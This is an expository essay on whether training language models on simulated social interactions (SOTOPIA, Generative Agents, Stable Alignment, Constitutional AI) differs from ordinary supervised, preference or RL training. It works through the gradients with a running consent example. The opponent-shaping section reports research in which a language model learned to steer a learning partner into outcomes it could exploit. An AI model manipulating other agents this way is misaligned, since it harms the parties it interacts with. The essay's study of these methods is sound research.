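# Whether training on simulated social interaction reduces to ordinary supervised or preference training

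## Simulated conversations and how models are trained on them

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text. They then adapt it, in smaller and more targeted rounds called *post-training*, into an assistant that answers questions and behaves acceptably. Since about 2023, some researchers have drawn some of their post-training data from simulated social interaction, meaning conversations in which language models play people with their own personalities and goals. They hope a model will learn social norms as people do, by interacting with others and getting their reactions. It is not yet known whether the interaction itself contributes anything to the trained model, or whether a well-made dataset would work equally well.

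### What a simulated interaction consists of

In *SOTOPIA* (2023), an environment from Carnegie Mellon University, language models play characters in a given scenario, each with a social goal. In one scene, a character has to talk a friend into a trip after the friend has already declined. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a training method built on this environment. At each turn, the model receives the scenario, its own character's profile and goal, the visible part of the other character's profile, and the conversation so far. It can then speak, make a gesture or facial expression, take a physical action such as showing photographs, or leave the conversation. Afterwards, another model (here GPT-4) grades each participant on seven scales, including believability, respect for social rules and, from 0 to 10, how far the character reached its goal.

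A simulated person is mostly text. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) divides such a person into a profile, a memory, a planning step and a set of possible actions. Memory needs a separate mechanism because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long simulation soon exceeds that limit.

The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), which filled a small game-like town, Smallville, with 25 characters, all run by the model then behind ChatGPT. Each character began as a one-paragraph description of its job, relationships and opinions. Each also had a log, the *memory stream*, that recorded in plain English what the character perceived. Before a character acted, the program scored every log entry for recency, importance and relevance to the present situation, then put the top entries into the model's prompt. The model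 itself rated importance, from 1 for brushing one's teeth to 10 for a break-up. Two or three times per simulated day, the model also wrote general conclusions from recent entries, and the program added them to the log. The researchers gave one character the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the invitation spread from character to character, and five of them turned up at the right time.

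Park and colleagues did not train the model, so it was the same after the simulation as before. A character "knew" about the party only because the prompt included a line from its log.

### From simulating people to training on them

Researchers next began training models on such conversations, and they justified this by analogy with people. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2024), Liu, Yang and colleagues wrote that people acquire norms by interacting, getting feedback and adjusting, while language models train in "social isolation". They used a simulated society to generate fine-tuning data. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, opens with the same comparison. In their method, a single model simulates the social consequences of a user's request among several parties,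 and a summary of the scene is used to guide the model's answer.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello divides human social learning into imitation, instruction and collaboration. In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) look for each of these in machine learning. They argue that predicting human text already resembles imitation and that training on human feedback resembles instruction. On that reading, a standard training pipeline already involves some social learning, but it lacks interaction in which the learner and its environment affect each other.

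Models still have trouble learning unstated social rules by watching others, which people do routinely. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models as newcomers in a simulated community with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. The newcomer had 200 steps to watch the others, see who was publicly sanctioned, and work out the rule. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the strongest afterwards finished its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of episodes. Models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they made poor use of the sanctions that others received. In the main test, the newcomer learned from information in its prompt, as the characters in Smallville did, whereas training changes a model's weights.

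### The vocabulary of training

A *policy*, written π, is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response in each context. If π gives a reply a probability of 0.2, that reply will appear about once in five tries. Training shifts these probabilities by changing the numbers inside the network, called its *parameters*.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability a model assigns to example responses. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT uses the same objective as the original training on raw text, but in practice the model learns to predict only the responses, not the prompts before them.

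*Preference training* uses responses labelled better or worse, usually in *preference pairs* that each contain one context, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. A common method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), widens the gap in probability between the two responses, measured against a reference copy of the model. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected response's falling more. In *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) name example responses and preference data as the two primary forms of alignment data, and treat social interaction as one possible source of the alignment signal.

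A *reward* is a number that scores a response or a whole conversation. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on its own sampled responses, weighting each by its reward. In the common variants, the weight depends on how the response's reward compares with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so responses that score above average become more likely and those that score below average become less likely.

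In simulated social training, a *rollout* is one complete conversation between the model and its *simulated partner*, a language model that plays the user or another person. In standard training from human feedback, as Lambert describes it, a rollout is a single prompt and a single response, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. A simulated partner replies to what the model has just written, so each response affects the next prompt.

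*On-policy* data comes from the current version of the model being trained, and *off-policy* data comes from other models or much older versions. Lambert observes that RL specialists use "on-policy" only for data from the exact current model, while people who work on preference training often also use it for data from the checkpoint where training started.

*Offline* training uses a dataset fixed in advance, and *online* training generates new data as the model changes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the model that generates the data. Training is offline if that model is never refreshed and fully online if it is refreshed after every update. They also tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates, and used the same DPO objective at every setting.

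Whether training is online or offline is separate from whether its data is on-policy or off-policy. If a developer records a thousand conversations from the initial model and then trains on that file for a week, the training is offline throughout, but the data starts on-policy and becomes more off-policy as training changes the model. Authors do not always use the terms in these senses. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes training with simulated users as "offline" because it happens before any real user is involved, although the method generates new rollouts during training.

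### From a conversation to a training example

Wang and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 write 100 social tasks for each round of training. They ran each task with 10 different pairs of characters, which made 1,000 conversations per round. GPT-4 played both characters in one version, and Mistral-7B, the much smaller model they wanted to improve, played both in the other.

1. **Rate.** GPT-4 scored each participant on how far the character had reached its goal.
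2. **Filter.** The researchers kept the better-rated performances and dropped the rest.
3. **Split.** They cut each remaining conversation into turns. Every turn became an input (the visible facts of the task plus the conversation up to that point) and an output (the action the character took).
4. **Train.** They ran SFT on these input-output pairs.

Wang and colleagues describe the version that uses the model's own conversations as a form of offline reinforcement learning. But its training step is plain SFT on a filtered file, so the names of the methods don't reliably indicate how the parameters are updated.

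The rating step deserves more suspicion than the others, because whatever the model learns from the simulation depends on the ratings. On the harder tasks, GPT-4 gave the best trained model 5.71 for reaching its goals, close to the 5.89 it gave a GPT-4 player. Human raters gave the same two 4.29 and 5.25, which suggests that GPT-4 overrated the model trained on its ratings.

Preference training needs a different third step. A preference pair requires two responses to the same context, and an ordinary conversation contains only one. The developer has to return to a given point, let the model answer several times, and compare the answers. For single prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. RL can skip the filter and keep bad rollouts, because their low reward trains the model to produce them less often.

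In each of these conversions, the partner's lines usually stay in the context, but the model does not learn to produce them. Lambert describes this standard practice, which is called *masking*. The finished data therefore reflects the simulated partner only in the words the model was responding to and in any effect the partner had on the score.

### What counts as ordinary training

Whether training on simulated conversations is ordinary training depends on what "ordinary" means. The narrow sense covers only offline SFT and offline DPO, which use examples or pairs prepared beforehand. A wider sense also includes online preference training and RL, and it has good support in current practice. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, has three stages by Lambert's account: SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and RL on about ten thousand prompts.

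Work with simulated partners has moved in the same direction. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) finds that on-policy rollouts are replacing conversations collected in advance. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) traces how RL for multi-turn agents came to use environments with simulated users, and gives the 2025 systems SWEET-RL and UserRL as examples. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a model writes an opening request, the assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation for several turns, and either the simulator or an outside judge provides the reward.

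If ordinary training includes online RL against a simulated user, the claim that these methods reduce to it is nearly true by definition. If ordinary training means training on a dataset fixed in advance, the claim is substantive and might be false.

### A running example

The rest of this discussion uses one example. Mia, a simulated user, asks an assistant to write an update for her team that mentions her colleague Tom's medical leave. The assistant can (A) ask whether Tom has agreed to this, or (B) write the update. Mia prefers B at first, but if the assistant chooses it, Tom later complains and the assistant has to try to repair the harm.

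| First response | Probability at the start | Mia's immediate rating | What follows | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks whether Tom agreed | 0.2 | 0.4 | Mia accepts the question (probability 0.8) | 1.0 |
| | | | Mia leaves (0.2) | 0.2 |
| B: writes the update | 0.8 | 0.9 | Tom complains; the assistant repairs the harm (0.3) | 0.5 |
| | | | Tom complains; the repair fails (0.7) | 0 |

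Across the possible continuations of the conversation, A's final rating averages 0.84 and B's averages 0.15, the reverse of their order in the immediate ratings. The odds that Mia accepts the question depend on how the developer built Mia, while the odds that the repair succeeds depend on the assistant and can change with training.

In 100 rollouts from the starting model, on average 20 open with A, of which 16 end in acceptance, and 80 open with B, of which 24 end in a successful repair. A developer who keeps every conversation with an immediate rating of at least 0.5 gets 80 examples of writing the update and none of asking. Applying the same threshold to the final rating keeps 40 conversations, 24 of which still open with B. A stricter threshold is needed to keep only the 16 accepted conversations that open with A. For preference training, the developer might pair one finished A conversation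 with one finished B conversation and label the first responses by final rating. A is then the chosen response 94 times in 100, and B is chosen only when Mia leaves in the A conversation and the repair works in the B conversation.

The resulting files differ greatly, and models trained on different ones would treat Tom quite differently, but each is a familiar type of file that any standard training program could read. The deflationary claim is that once simulated exchanges have become examples, preference pairs or rewarded responses, they change the model just as the same data from any other source would. On this view, the interaction is a way of producing training data and adds no further kind of learning.

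## The argument that a training update does not depend on where its data came from

The deflationary argument has three premises. They use the word *loss* for the quantity that training is designed to reduce, such as how improbable an example response is under the model.

1. A simulated exchange reaches the model's parameters only as text with labels or numbers attached.
2. Developers apply standard losses to that text.
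3. A training update depends only on the current parameters, the data and the loss.

Suppose the simulation produces a transcript in which the assistant asks whether Tom has agreed. The update would be identical if a paid writer had typed the same transcript and a developer had given it the same label, so in that sense the simulation is one more source of data.

The premise about updates is nearly accurate for training software. An update also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and on running averages of earlier updates, which most training programs keep. But the developer chooses the learning rate, and the averages come from earlier data, so neither contains a record of who wrote the text.

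The premise about text holds because the assistant and Mia exchange words. A training program computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. It cannot do this through a sampled word, because a small change either leaves the word as it was or swaps it for a different one, so no derivative runs from Mia's reply back into the assistant's sentence. Agents can avoid this limit by exchanging something other than words. In *Learning to Communicate* (2026), agents pass each other internal vectors, and the training signal runs back from the final answer through all of their messages. The loss is still the ordinary supervised one, but no human writer could have supplied the messages. This exception does not cover simulated people who talk in ordinary language.

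### Three senses of "reduces"

"Reduces to ordinary training" can mean three things. *Same form* means that each update has the same mathematical form as in a standard method. *Same replay* means that a developer could save all the data from an online run, train a fresh copy of the starting model on it in the same order, and get the same model. *Same result* means that a dataset fixed before training would have produced an equally good model.

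If the losses are standard, same form follows at once. Same replay follows from the premise about updates, applied one step at a time. Two copies with the same parameters see the same first batch, so they have the same parameters afterwards. They then see the same second batch, and so on to the end, apart from small rounding differences between machines. (Tang and colleagues ran a replay experiment on real models, which comes up later in connection with training on a model's own outputs.)

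However, a replay needs a recording of the original run. In that run, the model wrote the tenth batch of conversations after nine updates, so nobody had that batch before the ninth update. The replay argument shows only that a developer who has already run the simulation need not run it again.

Someone who says that simulated interaction "adds nothing special" usually means that a developer could have skipped it and got the same result. This assumes that somebody could have prepared an equally good dataset in advance for whatever norm the simulation teaches. Whether they could is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from norm to norm. The dataset must also be prepared without hindsight, because the saved file of an online run is itself a dataset, and replaying it would trivially give the same result.

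### The gradients of the three methods

A *gradient* lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. Moving the parameters along the gradient of log π(y), written ∇ log π(y), raises the probability of response y in its context fastest. SFT, DPO and the policy gradient (the basic method of RL) all move the parameters along directions of this kind.

| Method | Direction of the update |
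|---|---|
| SFT on an example y | ∇ log π(y) |
| DPO on a chosen response c and a rejected response d | β σ(−βm) × [∇ log π(c) − ∇ log π(d)] |
| Policy gradient with reward r | the average of r(y) ∇ log π(y) over the model's own responses |

In the DPO row, m measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen response since training began: m = log[π(c)/π_ref(c)] − log[π(d)/π_ref(d)], where π_ref is the reference copy. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The developer sets β, which controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference copy. The formula comes from differentiating the DPO loss, −log σ(βm). *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) notes that many researchers read this loss as a weighted SFT loss on the chosen response plus a negative signal on the rejected one.

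So each update is a weighted sum of ∇ log π terms. The methods differ in the size of the weight, its sign, and who wrote the response. SFT gives every example a weight of 1. DPO gives the chosen response a positive weight and the rejected one an equal negative weight. The policy gradient uses the reward as the weight, or the reward minus an average, which can be negative. The reward may depend on what happens several turns later, as when Tom complains.

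Mia's words drop out of all three sums, for different reasons. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its turns, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per turn. Mia's terms depend on the parameters of the model that plays her, so their gradient with respect to the assistant's parameters is zero and they drop out of the policy gradient automatically. In SFT they would not, so the developer has to mask them. The same practice extends to partners that don't use language. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a language model works with a frozen game-playing program, and the policy gradient covers only the positions that the language model generates.

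### The running example in numbers

In the running example, the assistant first chooses between asking about consent (A, with probability 0.2) and writing the update (B). Suppose the model gives each option a score, or *logit*, and converts the scores to probabilities with a *softmax*: π(A) = exp(s_A) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)]. As A's score rises, log π(A) rises at a rate of 1 − π(A) = 0.8, and log π(B) falls at a rate of π(A) = 0.2. These two rates and the weights give the update to A's score under each method.

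| Training signal | Calculation | Push on A's score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a transcript showing A | 1 × 0.8 | +0.8 |
| SFT on a transcript showing B | 1 × (−0.2) | −0.2 |
| DPO on A over B, at the reference model, β = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2) | +0.05 |
| Expected policy gradient on final ratings | 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.84 − 0.15) | +0.11 |
| Expected policy gradient on Mia's immediate ratings | 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.9) | −0.08 |

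The sizes in the last column are a poor guide to which method works best, because a developer chooses a separate learning rate for each. The signs matter more, since a policy gradient on Mia's immediate ratings makes the assistant less likely to ask, while one on the final ratings makes it more likely to. The simulation affects these rows only through four numbers. If a developer had typed in 0.84 and 0.15 by hand, the expected update would have been the same +0.11.

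The pushes also differ in how they change when a response is rare. Suppose the assistant asked about consent only once in a hundred conversations. SFT on a transcript showing A would then give a push of 0.99, and DPO at the reference model would still give 0.05. The expected policy gradient would shrink to 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.69, or about 0.007, because the model would hardly ever produce the rewarded response. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, describe SFT's strong push towards unlikely words as both a strength and a weakness, because a demonstrated word the model gives a low probability may be useful new information or a mistake in the data.

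### What the papers that unify SFT and RL claim

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) goes further and writes SFT itself as a kind of RL. It treats the model as if it sampled its own responses, gives each response a reward of 1 if it matches the example exactly and 0 otherwise, and divides that reward by the probability the model gave the response. In the running example, the model samples A with probability 0.2, so the average push is 0.2 × (1 ÷ 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.8, which is the SFT figure. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same identity in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, and conclude that training with both objectives "ultimately collapses to the RL objective".

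The identity is exact, but real SFT involves no sampling. Li and colleagues point out that the rewriting leaves the contexts unchanged, so the model still trains on the openings in the demonstrations, even if it would never produce them itself. The identity proves that the updates have the same form, but it doesn't show what would have happened with different data.

Researchers also disagree about what the identity explains. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing by a small probability makes SFT's gradients explode, and *On the Generalization of SFT* attributes SFT's weak generalisation to the same factor. Li and colleagues reply that the factor cancels, because the model samples a rare response proportionally less often. The figures above support Li and colleagues, at least for the scores, because SFT never pushes A's score by more than 1, however rare A becomes. Gan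 and colleagues' remedy may still be useful. They limit the weight on improbable words and compare each demonstration with answers from the model itself and from a larger model. With this method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 70.5% on a mathematics benchmark, against 60.7% after SFT.

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, fit SFT and several RL methods into one formula with four parts: the gradient of the response's probability, an estimate of how good the response was, a probability to divide by, and a term that turns off unstable updates. They derive it from an objective that is the sum of expected reward and closeness to a set of demonstrations. That objective already contains one term for RL and one for SFT, so the unification is partly built in. They say that the methods make different assumptions about the data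 and trade off bias and variance differently, and they do not claim that the methods are interchangeable. Their own method switches between SFT and RL according to how often the model's answers are correct. It scored 7 points higher than the strongest alternative on a mathematics competition test, which suggests that the choice of signal matters.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of this argument in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They use a single loss from the first raw text to the last round of RL. Each example is a sequence of words, and each word has a weight of zero or more. In SFT, words in the prompt have weight 0 and words in the response have weight 1. In RL with pass-or-fail rewards, words in a failed response have weight 0, and words in a successful one have a weight of 1 divided by the model's success rate on that prompt. On this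 account, training is one learning rule applied to a mixture of data that changes over time, and a simulated society would be another source of data for that mixture.

Song and colleagues limit the claim to "suitable" RL objectives. DPO, for example, does not fit a format that allows only weights of zero or more, because it gives the rejected response a negative weight. They add that when another model generates the responses, the update generally differs from the one RL would make on the current model's own responses. The data mixture also mattered in their experiments. They trained a small model on mathematics with RL and mixed in general text, varying its timing but keeping its average share at 0.5%. Stopping the general text halfway gave better final coding accuracy than a constant share, but the model kept less of its improvement in predicting the general text. They consider how to choose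 the mixture a central open question.

In *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues take the opposite starting point and sort methods by who generated the training text. They object that comparisons of methods often stop at the form of the objective. The source of the text determines which situations the model trains on. Text from outside can show the model behaviour it would rarely produce itself, while its own text exposes the mistakes it actually makes. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' mathematics. Both groups accept that the choice of data shapes the model. Everything a simulation might contribute is part of that data.

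### How one formula produces different models

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) explains precisely how methods with the same form can have different targets. Weighted SFT trains the model towards a policy in which each response's probability is proportional to its frequency in the file multiplied by its weight. Of the 100 conversations from the starting model, 20 open with A and 80 with B. Without weights, the target policy chooses A 20% of the time, so nothing changes. If the weights are the average final ratings, A's share is proportional to 0.2 × 0.84 and B's to 0.8 × 0.15, so the target policy chooses A 58% of the time. If the weights are Mia's immediate ratings, it chooses A 10% of the time. All three cases use the same transcripts and the same form of loss.

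Which model wrote the text can also act as a weight. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that SFT on a model's own successful attempts is a special case of RL with a reward of 1 for success. If a different model wrote the successful attempts, the effective reward is that model's probability of producing the text divided by the current model's. Suppose a larger model asks about consent in 80% of its conversations, the current model does so in 20%, and the developer keeps all the larger model's transcripts without rating them. Each transcript showing A then has an effective reward of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each showing B has an effective reward of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

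Updates with the same form start to give different results once training lasts more than one step. Of the 100 conversations, 40 passed the threshold of 0.5 on the final rating, 16 opening with A and 24 with B. SFT on these 40 pushes A's score by an average of (16 × 0.8 − 24 × 0.2) ÷ 40 = 0.2. Song and colleagues' RL rule gives every successful conversation a weight of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, and the average push over all 100 conversations is also 0.2, so supervised and reinforcement learning make the same first update.

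If the developer keeps training on the same file, the assistant settles at asking 40% of the time, because that is the share in the file. Suppose instead that the developer discards the file at that point and runs 100 new conversations. Of these, 40 open with A and 32 of those pass, while 60 open with B and 18 of those pass, so A's share of the new file is 64%. Two more rounds raise that share to 83% and then 93%, if the odds that Mia accepts the question and that a repair succeeds stay the same.

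With these numbers, fresh conversations clearly beat the first batch. But a developer who already knew that the assistant should ask could have written a file containing only A and reached nearly 100% without any simulation. Whether training without simulation can reach the same result therefore depends on what people know before training starts and can put into examples, which the formula for the gradient doesn't show.

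### When the partner is learning too

So far Mia has stayed the same throughout training. If she were also learning, the assistant might try to influence what she learned. Methods for doing this, called *opponent shaping*, are the hardest case for the premise that the losses are standard.

The original method is LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Write V₁ for the learner's expected reward and V₂ for the partner's. Both depend on the learner's parameters θ₁ and the partner's parameters θ₂. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁ and treats the partner as part of the scenery. A LOLA learner predicts the partner's next training step, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where η is the step size and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. It then raises the reward it would get after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). What the partner learns depends on how the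 learner behaves, so the update gains a further term:

η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

This second derivative runs through the partner's own learning, which no standard loss for language models does.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged a reward of −1.98 per round, about the reward for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, close to the −1 for mutual cooperation. They mostly learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

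Part of the deflationary argument still applies to LOLA. Foerster and colleagues also show how to estimate the extra term from sampled games. Multiplied out, their estimate is again a sum of ∇ log π terms for the learner's own moves, each weighted by how much the learner would gain from what the partner learns in that game. So LOLA has the same form in the loose sense that it is a weighted sum, and a replay would work if the file included the weights. But the premise about standard losses fails, because nobody can calculate these weights from the transcript and the rewards alone. The learner also needs the partner's parameters or an estimate of them. In a coin-collecting game where taking the other player's colour hurts that player, LOLA learners with access to the parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate them did so about 60% of the time.

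No current method for training language models appears to differentiate through a partner's learning. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, call LOLA impractical for models of this size because its complexity grows with the square of the number of parameters. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, say that existing shaping methods cannot be applied directly to language models. Their method instead includes the partner's learning in the rollout. The partner updates its parameters after every game of 20 rounds, while the shaping model receives a running count of past moves and updates only after five games, on its total reward. The method uses the loss from PPO, a standard RL method. A language model of about two billion parameters trained this way learned to steer its partner into outcomes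 it could exploit.

Piche and colleagues use a different substitute, Advantage Alignment. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) derived it for small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* and proved that earlier shaping methods implicitly do the same thing. The method keeps the ordinary policy gradient but changes the weight on each move. An *advantage* is how much better a move turned out than average. The new weight is the learner's own advantage plus a second term. That term is the partner's advantage from the move multiplied by the sum of the learner's earlier advantages, with recent ones counting most. Moves that help the partner therefore gain weight if the game has gone well for the learner so far, and lose weight if it has gone badly. Training needs the partner's rewards but no derivative of the partner's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained with the full method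 averaged 2.96 points per round. Without the second term they averaged 1.0, and every training run ended in greedy play.

Cooperation can emerge even without that change to the weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on the prisoner's dilemma with standard RL. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against fixed players with randomly chosen strategies, and it had to work out from the moves which kind it was facing. The models learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed players but kept the same RL method and loss, the models ended up defecting, so the difference came from the partners they had met.

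## Simulated societies used as a source of fine-tuning data

Some systems fit the deflationary argument almost exactly, because their simulation ends before training begins and the model being trained takes no part in it. The best-known example is Stable Alignment, the training method that Liu and colleagues built on their simulated society.

### How Stable Alignment produces its data

The society, called Sandbox, consists of 100 agents on a 10 × 10 grid, each run by a language model whose parameters stay fixed. Liu and colleagues set up three such societies, one run by GPT-4 and two by older OpenAI models. They took 9,662 questions on controversial or risky subjects from a public Anthropic dataset. One example is how to steal from a cash register without getting caught. Each question goes through four steps:

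1. An agent drafts an answer. If it has answered a very similar question before, its prompt includes that earlier answer, which keeps its opinions consistent.
2. Some of the other agents rate the draft from 1 to 7 and give their reasons.
3. The first agent revises its answer in the light of this feedback and stores the new version in its memory.
4. ChatGPT, acting as an observer without a memory, rates the answer before and after the revision.

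The prompt for peer feedback lists the values to apply: an answer should be harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. So the agents did not have to work out what their society valued, whereas newcomers in NormGym had to discover an unstated rule.

Liu and colleagues turned the records into 169,000 training samples of three kinds, one for each stage of training. (Their appendix gives lower figures, 42,000 and 93,800, for the two released versions.)

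| Stage | What the prompt contains | What the model learns to write | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A question | The best-rated answer, rather than lower-rated ones | CPO |
| Self-critic | A question and an answer, good or bad | Feedback on the answer | SFT |
| Realignment | A question and a bad answer | Feedback, then a better answer | CPO |

CPO stands for *contrastive preference optimisation*, a loss that Liu and colleagues designed for this data. Each training batch holds four answers to one question. Write J for the SFT loss on an answer, −log π(answer), and r for its rating:

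J_diff = the sum, over the lower-rated answers i, of max{J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i) × M, 0}

J_CPO = J_best + λ × J_diff

The first term of J_CPO is ordinary SFT on the best answer. The second penalises the model for each lower-rated answer to which it still assigns too much probability. The penalty disappears once the best answer is more probable than that answer by a margin, which grows with the difference in their ratings. The constant M scales the margin, and λ, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.2, weights the penalties.

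Differentiating this loss gives another weighted sum of ∇ log π terms, like those of SFT and DPO. While all three penalties apply, the best answer has a weight of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 and each of the others has a weight of −0.2. (The published pseudocode averages the penalties instead of adding them, so the weights become 1.2 and about −0.07.)

Suppose the society in the running example rates asking about consent (A) at 6 and writing the update (B) at 2, and that M is 0.5. The required margin is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. The assistant initially chooses A with probability 0.2, so the penalty applies, and the push on A's score is 1.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.0, compared with 0.8 under plain SFT on A. The penalty stops once A is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as B, meaning the assistant asks 88% of the time. After that, the update is plain SFT.

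### The trained model never took part

Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's small open model LLaMA 7B that others had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They ran the simulation offline and kept LLaMA 7B out of it, because models can deteriorate when they train on their own output. They also stored the data for all three stages in a fixed order before training.

The reduction therefore holds for Stable Alignment in all three senses. The updates have the standard form, anyone with the stored data can repeat the run without a simulation, and a dataset fixed before training is enough for the same result, because the method itself used one.

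In Sandbox, the models' parameters did not change as they interacted. LLaMA 7B then learned from a record of their conversations, much as it had earlier learned from text on the internet, and it never got a reaction to anything it had written. This weakens the analogy with human learning that Liu and colleagues used to justify the method. It is still an open question whether the society produced a better record than a simpler procedure would have.

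### What the results measure

Human raters scored the trained models' answers for alignment from 1 to 10. In the adversarial version of the test, the researchers added a bad answer to the end of each prompt.

| Training | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| SFT on the well-rated answers | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| RRHF, which learns from rankings | 6.40 | 6.24 |
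| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |

The models are several generations old, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, the rise from 3.49 to 8.23 looked like strong support for learning from a simulated society. But every method after the first row of the table used data from the same society, so the differences between them come from how each used that data. SFT discarded the bad answers, the ratings and the feedback, while Stable Alignment used all of them.

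Much of the gain on adversarial prompts came from the realignment stage, which trains on prompts that contain a bad answer, as the adversarial test prompts do. This stage also raised the score on ordinary prompts, and it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 47% to 53%, so familiarity with the format cannot be the whole explanation. Still, a developer could build realignment samples from any collection of bad answers, explanations and better answers, whoever wrote them.

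Only two of the comparisons bear on the society itself. In one, Liu and colleagues trained on data from agents without memory, and the model improved more slowly and ended up less aligned, as measured by a reward model. They credit the difference to multi-agent interaction, but they describe the weaker condition only as ordinary distillation (training one model on another's output) from memoryless agents, so memory and interaction may both have differed between the conditions.

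The other comparison, in the appendix, used data from a simulation with a single agent. On ordinary prompts the resulting model scored 7.22, so one agent produced 93% of the full society's improvement over Alpaca. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, Alpaca scored 10.6, the single-agent model 11.5 and the society model 13.7 (higher is better), so one agent produced only 29% of the improvement. With LLaMA-2, the shares were 91% and 39%. The full procedure clearly produced better data for the toxic prompts.

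But Liu and colleagues note that the single agent could not improve its answers during the simulation. Removing the society therefore also removed the revisions, and either change could explain the drop. To separate the two, the missing control would have the same teacher models draft an answer, criticise it against the same list of values and revise it, without a grid, neighbours or memory. It should also use as many model calls as the society did.

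### Critique and revision without a society

A method of this kind already existed. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a single model criticise and rewrite its own answers. They began with a model that they had trained only to be helpful and gave it a prompt designed to elicit something harmful, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. They then asked the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, according to a written principle, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. The model did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 each time. Finally, they ran SFT on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. (A second phase of RL followed.)

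Constitutional AI closely resembles Sandbox. Both methods go from a draft to criticism, revision and then fine-tuning, and in both the researchers wrote down the values in advance. Sandbox adds several critics, a memory for each agent and numerical ratings. Liu and colleagues did not include Constitutional AI among their baselines.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the criticism was necessary. They asked models of different sizes to rewrite their answers without criticising them first, and scored the results with a model trained on human judgements of harmlessness. Writing a critique first improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques even when its revision was an improvement.

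This gives some reason to doubt that the neighbours' comments mattered much in Sandbox, whose agents ran on large models. But feedback from several separate agents might be more accurate than a model's criticism of itself, and Bai and colleagues did not test that.

### One model playing every part

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* tests its simulator, MATRIX, with a comparison much closer to the missing control. A monopolylogue is a performance in which one actor plays all the characters. In MATRIX, one language model plays the user, the other people affected and objects such as a bank. It also plays a *modulator*, which decides whether each action is plausible and who would notice it.

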